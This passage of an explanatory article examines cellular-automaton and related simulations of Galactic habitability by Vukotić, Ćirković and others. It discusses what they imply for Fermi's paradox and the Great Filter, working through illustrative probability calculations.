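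During development, a numerical error made civilizations arise from complex life about three times too readily. Vukotić and Ćirković found it encouraging that the clusters and V/V₀ changed little, but this cycle leads one to expect that. Cutting the time between complex life and civilization from 600 million years to 190 million raises the share of time with a civilization only from 0.55 to 0.62 percent, because the 3 billion years needed to regain complex life take up most of the cycle. The accidental test is therefore weak evidence of how the results would respond to a longer-lived civilization.

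Colonization could raise the share, but it is very slow in this model. Ten parsecs in 110 million years is about 90 metres per second, the speed of a fast train. Annis's slower ship, which moves as fast as Earth orbits the Sun, would cover the distance in about 330,000 years. Colonizing one new cell takes slightly longer in the model than colonizing the entire Galaxy does on the longest Fermi–Hart timescale. A front would need 44 billion years to cross the ring, a distance of 400 cells. The physical speed of colonization depends on the resolution of the grid. The hexagonal comparison used the same 110 million years with cells 100 parsecs wide, so its front would move ten times as fast and cross the ring in 4.4 billion years.

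These figures are hard to reconcile with the clusters that span the ring. A front moving one cell per 110 million years would advance only 23 cells between the time civilizations first became numerous and step 9,500. Either many separate settlements merged, or colonization in the code was faster than the table suggests.

That depends on how the program turns timescales into probabilities. *Advanced aspects of Galactic habitability* (Đošović, Vukotić and Ćirković, 2019) gives the fullest description. Each cell receives a random number between 0 and 1 for each possible change. The change happens once its cumulative probability, given the time the cell has spent in its present state, exceeds that number. According to the paper, the 2012 model worked similarly, using a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. This amounts to drawing each waiting time from a bell curve with the mean and spread given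 in the table. For the origin of life, where the mean and spread are equal, about 16 percent of cells would get simple life immediately.

Colonization also depends on which elapsed time the model uses. The 2019 model uses how long the colonizing civilization has existed, whereas the 2010 formula uses how long the target cell has been in its current state. The wording of the 2012 paper is compatible with either, or with a constant chance of colonization at every step. The last column below gives an estimate of the largest share of the ring that civilizations could hold over time if each lasted 20 million years.

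| Rule for colonization | Consequence | Upper limit on share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of 1 in 110 per step for each neighbour | about 1.5 colonies per civilization while all eight neighbours are free | about 30% |
| Clock measures the colonizer's age | almost every civilization collapses before it can colonize | about 0.6% |
| Clock measures the target's time in its present state | cells with long-established life fall almost at once, then need 110 million years before resettlement | about 15% |

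At the 30 percent limit, so few neighbouring cells are free that each civilization founds only one colony on average. On a real grid the limit is lower, because colonies of the same civilization block each other. The clusters that span the ring rule out a clock based on the colonizer's age, because under that rule civilizations would occupy only 0.6 percent of the cells and be too scattered to form a chain 400 cells long. Under the other two rules, colonization could spread much further than the simple front calculation implies, but the collapse still prevents civilizations from filling the ring, regardless of the catastrophes.

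In the 2019 version of Lineweaver's distribution, planet formation peaks 1.5 billion years into the simulation. Adding 4.6 billion years puts the first large wave of civilizations at about 6.1 billion years, though some cells would reach that stage much earlier. In the 2012 runs, civilizations appear in significant numbers only at about 7 billion years. Resets caused by catastrophes could account for a delay of that size.

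Vukotić and Ćirković leave testing the model's sensitivity to individual inputs to later work. They do not report a run without resets or one without the collapse. Those two runs would show which input keeps the ring empty.

The collapse row is also hard to justify by the paper's own reasoning. Vukotić and Ćirković observe that no mass extinction since the rise of animals has returned life on Earth to its earlier, simpler stage, yet civilizations in their model return to that stage after 20 million years on average. In their plans for future models, they call it reasonable to assume that an advanced civilization "cannot be easily degraded" and suggest that only a disaster sterilizing the whole planet might degrade one. A rerun with durable civilizations would have brought the automaton closer to Annis's proposal, which depends on their survival.

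### Stars that move

Vukotić and Ćirković acknowledge several other simplifications. The model leaves out the disk's thickness, the movement of planetary systems up and down through it, and the possible settlement of space outside the ring. It also leaves out panspermia, the possible spread of simple life between planetary systems on its own, which they expect to take about a billion years even between neighbours. The grid does not rotate. In the real Galaxy, stars nearer the centre complete their orbits sooner, which they say would deform clusters over 100 million years or more.

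Motion matters more than this list suggests, because colonizing one neighbouring cell takes roughly 100 million years in the model. In that time, two adjacent cells at the Sun's distance from the Galactic centre, one slightly closer in, would drift about 30 parsecs apart. Individual stars mix faster. Vukotić's 2021 lecture cites an estimate that about 20 stars pass within one parsec of the Sun every million years. At that rate, some 400 stars would pass that close to a civilization that lasted 20 million years, yet in the automaton such a civilization would usually fail to colonize even one neighbouring cell.

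The group's next large model, described in *Grandeur in this view of life* (Vukotić, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2016), included the motion of stars. It used an N-body simulation, which calculates how a large number of particles move under their mutual gravity, to follow gas and stars in an isolated galaxy similar to the Milky Way for 10 billion years. The model counted a star particle's surroundings as habitable when the local density of stars and the rate of star formation were below thresholds typical of the Sun's neighbourhood and the particle had a suitable share of metals.

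The habitable region moved outward, and by the end of the simulation habitable stars were most concentrated 10 to 15 kiloparsecs from the centre, beyond the outer edge of the automaton's ring. The particles that had spent nearly all their lives in habitable surroundings were typically about 16 kiloparsecs out and 3 billion years old. Of the particles roughly as old as the Sun that had spent at least 90 percent of their lives in such surroundings, fewer than 1 percent were at 8 to 10 kiloparsecs, where the Sun is. Forgan and colleagues also found the outer disk more habitable than expected, using a simulation of the Milky Way and its neighbours, but a 2011 model by Gowanlock and colleagues had placed most habitable planets much closer to the centre. The thresholds favour the outskirts because they exclude any region more crowded than our own.

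The N-body model has no civilizations, and with particles of 50,000 solar masses each, it is too coarse to follow single planetary systems or the supernovae that might sterilize them. It therefore can't replace the automaton as a model of colonization. Vukotić and colleagues still apply it to Fermi's paradox. They conclude that the best places for life have stars younger than the Sun, so other civilizations may be less advanced than ours.

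Their own counts give this limited support. About 41,000 particles meet the paper's basic standard of spending more than half their lives in habitable surroundings, and some 43 percent of those are over 5 billion years old, older than the Sun. Only about 290 particles meet the 90 percent standard on which the conclusion rests, but 25 of them are also over 5 billion years old. Those 25 represent more than a million Suns' worth of stars around which a civilization could have had a head start.

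## What the simulations imply for Fermi's paradox and the Great Filter

The 2012 automaton can produce many different Galactic histories depending on its inputs, and nobody knows the true values of most of those inputs. But the real history produced humans, who have found no one else in the Galaxy. Vukotić and Ćirković therefore use this observation as a boundary condition, a known fact that any acceptable history has to match. If a set of inputs usually produces a Galaxy full of detectable civilizations, it is probably wrong.

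### Testing histories against the silence

The condition has a hard and a soft form. In the hard form, we see no one because no civilization in the Galaxy is able or willing to travel and communicate between the stars. The soft form excludes fewer histories because it allows such civilizations to exist without our having seen them. Colonization may have passed our region by, or they may be leaving us alone on purpose, an idea known as the zoo hypothesis.

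Vukotić and Ćirković think their 2012 runs are compatible with the soft form, because civilizations occupy little of the ring and the large clusters have gaps in which a planet like Earth could sit. They concede that people living in a gap should still be able to see some of the works of advanced civilizations elsewhere. Ćirković had made the same objection in 2009 to earlier models of patchy colonization. They liked the zoo hypothesis even less, and in 2008 had called ideas of this kind "next to useless in any practical scientific sense".

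The 2012 paper also suggests a more precise condition: no civilization at least a million years older than ours exists within 100 parsecs of the Sun. Vukotić and Ćirković did not apply it to their runs, but a rough calculation shows how demanding it is. A circle of that radius covers about 314 of the model's cells. Suppose civilizations hold 0.55 percent of all cells, the share that the model's 20-million-year collapse would produce by itself, and that 95 percent of them are more than a million years old. If they are scattered at random, the chance that none lies within the circle is

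(1 − 0.0055 × 0.95)³¹⁴ ≈ 19%

Clustering would raise this chance. But if civilizations held 5 percent of the cells, the chance would fall below one in a million, so even a mostly empty Galaxy can fail the test.

So far, the lack of any detected extraterrestrial civilization can rule out very little, because Vukotić and Ćirković ran the 2012 model with only one set of main inputs. For later runs, they proposed to keep the three timescales taken from Earth, merge most of the other probabilities, and vary the three or four that remained.

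### The phase transition and its predictions

In their 2008 paper, Ćirković and Vukotić propose three periods of Galactic history to explain the silence. In the first, the Galaxy had no life. In the second, which covers most of its history since then, it has had pockets of simple life, while frequent resets have suppressed anything more complex. In the third, still to come, one or a few civilizations will occupy the whole Galaxy. The phase transition is the change from the second period to the third, and they guess that it takes about as long as the Fermi–Hart timescale, at most 100 million years.

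Vukotić and Ćirković place humanity inside the transition. They write that complex life was absent from the Galaxy about 100 million years ago and will fill it about 100 million years from now. Earth had dinosaurs 100 million years ago, so the claim about the past makes sense only for intelligent life. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic Life in Context* (2009) describes the result as a galaxy "aswarm with intelligence", most of it near our own stage of development.

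Ćirković and Vukotić drew several predictions from this account:

- Nobody will find traces of civilizations much older than ours, and any civilization we do discover will be of similar age.
- No signals will arrive from other galaxies, because resets are declining at about the same pace in other spiral galaxies like ours.
- Simple life will turn out to be widespread, both in the Solar System and beyond.
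- Better fossil evidence will confirm that the average risk of extinction on Earth has fallen over time. Most mass extinctions will coincide with Galactic catastrophes, whose radiation may have left traces on the Moon.

Some of these would do little to distinguish the phase transition from other explanations. The Rare Earth hypothesis also implies widespread simple life, as the authors point out, and a falling extinction risk could have causes within the Solar System or in life itself. The link between extinctions and Galactic catastrophes is more distinctive, but an asteroid caused the best-known extinction, the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which counts against the link.

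Giant elliptical galaxies pose a problem for the prediction about other galaxies. Most cosmic explosions occur where stars are forming, and these galaxies now form very few stars. For this reason, a 2015 study reported in *Habitability of Galaxies and the Application of Merger Trees in Astrobiology* (Stojković, Vukotić and Ćirković, 2019) judged them the best places for life today. If falling reset rates trigger the transition, many ellipticals should have gone through it long before the Milky Way did. Yet Ćirković noted in 2009 that surveys of other galaxies had found no civilization using energy on the scale of a whole galaxy. Ellipticals may be unsuitable for intelligence for some other reason, but that reason might also apply to the Milky Way.

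The first prediction conflicts with Vukotić and Ćirković's later model. In the 2012 runs, civilizations appear in significant numbers 3 billion years ago, a span thirty times the longest Fermi–Hart timescale. Most of the early ones have since collapsed, but they would have left ruins far older than humanity. The occupied share of the ring also rises slowly over the last 2 billion years, with no sudden change near the present. In the 2008 model, the Galaxy is silent because civilizations have only just become possible, but in the 2012 runs they have existed for billions of years without filling it.

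### The coincidence of living now

A transition of 100 million years takes up one percent of a 10-billion-year history. It seems suspicious that we happen to live during it, especially since Vukotić and Ćirković rely on the Copernican assumption that Earth is typical. Ćirković admits that the explanation requires us to live in a "rather special epoch".

Ćirković and Vukotić reply that an observation-selection effect makes it unsurprising that we live during the transition, however short it is. Fermi's question can be asked only then, because nobody existed to wonder about aliens before the transition and nobody will find the Galaxy silent after it.

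The reply is sound within its limits, but it starts from the fact that we are asking the question. In 2004 the physicist Ken Olum raised a harder problem by starting from the fact that we are observers at all. As Ćirković summarizes the argument, a civilization like ours has about 10¹⁰ members, while one that fills a galaxy might have 10¹⁹. Even if 99 percent of civilizations are small, nearly all observers belong to the large ones. The chance that a randomly chosen observer lives in a small civilization is then about one in ten million, though Ćirković gives one in a hundred million. Anyone who thinks the Galaxy is about to fill with intelligent life therefore has to explain why we are among the few observers who came before.

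The strength of Fermi's paradox depends largely on which observers are counted. In their 2008 paper, Vukotić and Ćirković ask how probable it is that "newly-emerged observers" will face Fermi's question, which in effect counts each independent origin of intelligence once. Counting this way largely removes the problem, because few new species would evolve intelligence in a Galaxy that others had already filled. Olum counts every individual, including the descendants of colonists. Ćirković, who published a reply in 2006, finds systematic faults in Olum's conclusions. But in the 2008 paper he and Vukotić treat Olum's puzzle as separate from Fermi's and say it is unclear how far the phase transition helps to solve it.

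### A filter that weakens

Resets matter for the Great Filter because they offer a reason for past silence that need not apply to the future. Ćirković points out that explanations of the silence tend to have implications for our own future. For example, if other civilizations are missing because they destroyed themselves, we will probably destroy ourselves too. He notes that some researchers, including Hanson, therefore hope that intelligence is unique to Earth. He wanted an explanation that allowed optimism both about finding aliens and about humanity's future.

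Resets act before a species reaches our stage, so they belong to the early part of the Great Filter, and they become less frequent over time. If resets explain the silence, it would reflect how hard it used to be to reach our stage, and we could infer little from it about what happens afterwards.

A calculation with invented numbers, comparing four explanations for the silence, shows how much reassurance this gives. Under "rare origins", some step before our stage is extremely improbable. Under "late filter", nearly all civilizations fail after reaching our stage. "No filter" means that civilizations arise easily and spread, and "resets" means that catastrophes held them back until recently. Silence has probability 1 under the first two explanations and 0 under "no filter". Under "resets" it has probability 0.5, because a planet that escaped the catastrophes might have produced an early civilization.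 Multiplying each explanation's prior probability by its probability of silence, then dividing by the sum of these products, 0.7, gives the fourth column.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of silence | Probability given silence | If the resets' prior goes to "no filter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare origins | 0.3 | 1 | 43% | 50% |
| Late filter | 0.3 | 1 | 43% | 50% |
| No filter | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
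| Resets | 0.2 | 0.5 | 14% | – |

The possibility of resets lowers the probability of a late filter from 50 to 43 percent. Silence is still bad news, because that probability was only 30 percent before taking the silence into account. Even if resets made silence certain, the probability of a late filter would be 37.5 percent. If the catastrophes were too weak to keep the Galaxy quiet, the probability would return to 50 percent.

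Resets make a larger difference to how we should react to finding simple life elsewhere. Suppose astronomers discovered microbes that originated independently of life on Earth, and that this discovery had a probability of 0.2 if origins are rare and 1 under the other explanations. The probability of a late filter would then rise to 65 percent with resets among the explanations, and to 83 percent without them. Resets therefore weaken Hanson's warning about such discoveries somewhat, because if catastrophes explain why we see no other civilizations, the early steps could be easy without a late filter ahead of us.

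Olum's way of counting observers would change these results drastically. Under "resets", our position in a small, early civilization would be extremely improbable, because the Galaxy would be about to fill up. It would also be extremely improbable under "rare origins" if humanity goes on to settle the Galaxy, because nearly all humans would then live in the future. Only the late filter would remain likely. This reasoning is close to the Doomsday argument, that humanity probably won't last long given our place among all the humans who will ever live. Ćirković and Vukotić mention that argument as a related puzzle. Readers who reject it also have grounds to discount Olum's objection.

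The 2012 automaton is less reassuring than the 2008 account because its 20-million-year collapse is itself a late filter. Such a distant collapse doesn't immediately threaten humanity, and by the faster estimates a civilization could cross the Galaxy many times before collapsing. But in the model the collapse is enough to keep the ring mostly empty, so the emptiness isn't evidence that an early, weakening filter explains the silence.

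### The 2019 automaton

Đošović and colleagues carried out the kind of search postponed in the 2012 paper, but without modeling where sites are in the Galaxy. Their automaton has 1,000 habitable sites, and a civilization can colonize any other site that has life. Leaving out positions let them use steps of 10,000 years, a hundred times shorter than before, over a span of 10 billion years. Sites pass from no life to simple life in about 500 million years, to complex life in another 3 billion and to a civilization in another 600 million. A site drops out when its star's stable lifetime ends.

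Đošović and colleagues varied the average time before a catastrophe destroys a civilization and the time a civilization takes to attempt a new colony. They gave each 121 values, from 10,000 to 10 billion years, which made 14,641 combinations. They ran each combination 100 times and counted the civilizations at the end of each run.

The dividing line between full and empty outcomes lies roughly where the two times are equal. A civilization that lasts ten times as long as it needs to found a colony can found about ten, and each of those can do the same, so civilizations spread until they run out of sites. One that lasts a tenth as long usually founds none. When both times exceed about 100 million years, colonization matters less, because sites recover by themselves. Without colonization, a site that has reached complex life holds a civilization for a fraction

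T / (T + 600)

of the time, where T is the average survival time in millions of years. That comes to 1.6 percent for 10 million years, 14 percent for 100 million and 63 percent for a billion.

According to the paper, the largest part of the parameter space has very low habitability, but it gives no percentage for the rest. Across all parameter combinations, the mean number of civilizations at the end is 392 out of 1,000 sites. To produce that mean, at least 32 percent of the combinations must end with more than 100 civilizations, even if each of those fills all 1,000 sites. Silence is therefore a common outcome in the model, but a substantial share of combinations end with many civilizations.

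In the published abstract, Đošović and colleagues say that their results imply less fine-tuning in resolving Fermi's paradox. A broad region of nearly empty outcomes would mean that explaining the silence doesn't require finely tuned values. But the size of that region depends on the range of values they chose. If they had set the shortest survival time for a civilization at a million years instead of 10,000, much of the empty region would have disappeared, and nobody knows which limit is more realistic.

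The catastrophes in this model also differ from Annis's resets in that they strike only civilizations, reduce them to complex life and occur at a constant average rate. This late filter never weakens, so the model can't show a phase transition like the one described in 2008. Đošović and colleagues instead point to outcomes that match observations and are "quasi-stationary", meaning that the number of civilizations stays roughly steady. In 2008, Ćirković and Vukotić had attributed much of the paradox to the unstated assumption that the Galaxy is in equilibrium.

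### How strong are the catastrophes?

Schleicher and Bovino (2022), in *The Fermi paradox*, independently modelled astrophysical catastrophes and colonization in the same equations. They followed the numbers of planets with no life, simple life, land animals and civilizations over 10 billion years. They used Annis's 200 million years for the step from animals to civilizations, and the same 5-billion-year decay time as the Belgrade models for the rate of gamma-ray bursts. But they assumed that a burst harms life only within 3 kiloparsecs, about 1 percent of the Galactic disk, and that such bursts now occur every 170 million years. They also included supernovae and early radiation from the black hole at the Galaxy's centre.

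Schleicher and Bovino's reference case ends with about 10 million civilizations. Removing all the astrophysical catastrophes raises that number by a factor of about three (two, according to the abstract), and making them ten times as strong lowers it about tenfold. Schleicher and Bovino conclude that these effects are too weak to resolve the paradox. Supernovae matter more than gamma-ray bursts in their model, but they probably overestimate the damage from supernovae, because they compare the area a supernova sterilizes with the area of the disk and ignore the disk's thickness.

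Colonization has a much larger effect. In the reference case, a civilization lasts a million years but would need 10 million to found a colony. If it founds a colony every million years instead, the number of civilizations rises about tenfold, and at one colony every 330,000 years, nearly every habitable planet has a civilization. As in the 2019 automaton, the threshold lies where a civilization founds about one colony before it dies. If Schleicher and Bovino are right about the strength of the catastrophes, the chance of silence under "resets" in the table above should be close to zero. But the catastrophes in their model strike independently of one another and mostly affect small regions, so the model does not test the case Vukotić and Ćirković had in mind, in which one event resets most of the Galaxy.

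### Silence without resets

Some researchers explain the silence without any shared catastrophe. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, calculate the probability that we would have received a signal by now. Planets in their model evolve independently through four stages, from no life to a "Space Age" in which a civilization can send and receive signals. A signal has to reach us during the roughly 65 years we have been listening. In an example based partly on Earth's history, with civilizations that broadcast for 1,000 years on average, the chance of contact is 23 percent if we can detect signals from up to 500 light-years away, and 5.5 percent if we can detect them only from up to 300 light-years away.

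Spahn and Teufl then drew 100,000 combinations of inputs at random. The median chance of contact was below 42 percent, and below 6 percent when planets took about as long as Earth to reach the Space Age. A lack of radio contact is therefore unsurprising even without resets. But the calculation covers only radio signals from nearby stars, and Fermi's paradox is also about why nobody has settled the Galaxy. Spahn and Teufl also assumed an average Space Age of 10 to 10,000 years, which is far too little time to cross the Galaxy. If no civilization lasts longer than that, the silence is the result of a late filter.

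Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that the paradox arises largely from treating guesses as known values. Suppose the expected number of civilizations in the Galaxy is equally likely to be 10,000 or 0.0001. The average is about 5,000, yet there is about a 50 percent chance that nobody else exists. Scientific uncertainty about the origin of life covers a much wider range. The 2012 automaton leaves out that uncertainty because its timescales for life and intelligence come from Earth's record. Including it makes "rare origins" more plausible. If the 0.2 assigned to "no filter" in the table were moved to "rare origins", the final probability of a late filter would be 33 percent instead of 43.

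In a model that Hanson and three colleagues developed in 2021, some civilizations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Species like ours can therefore appear only in regions these civilizations have not reached, and we see none of them because their light arrives only shortly before their ships do. The argument resembles Ćirković and Vukotić's selection effect, since in both cases a species can ask "where is everybody?" only before colonists arrive. But Hanson and his colleagues attribute the silence of the Milky Way to hard steps like Carter's, which make expanding civilizations so rare that most galaxies never produce one. Their model does not involve resets, and its expanding civilizations raise Olum's question again on a larger scale.
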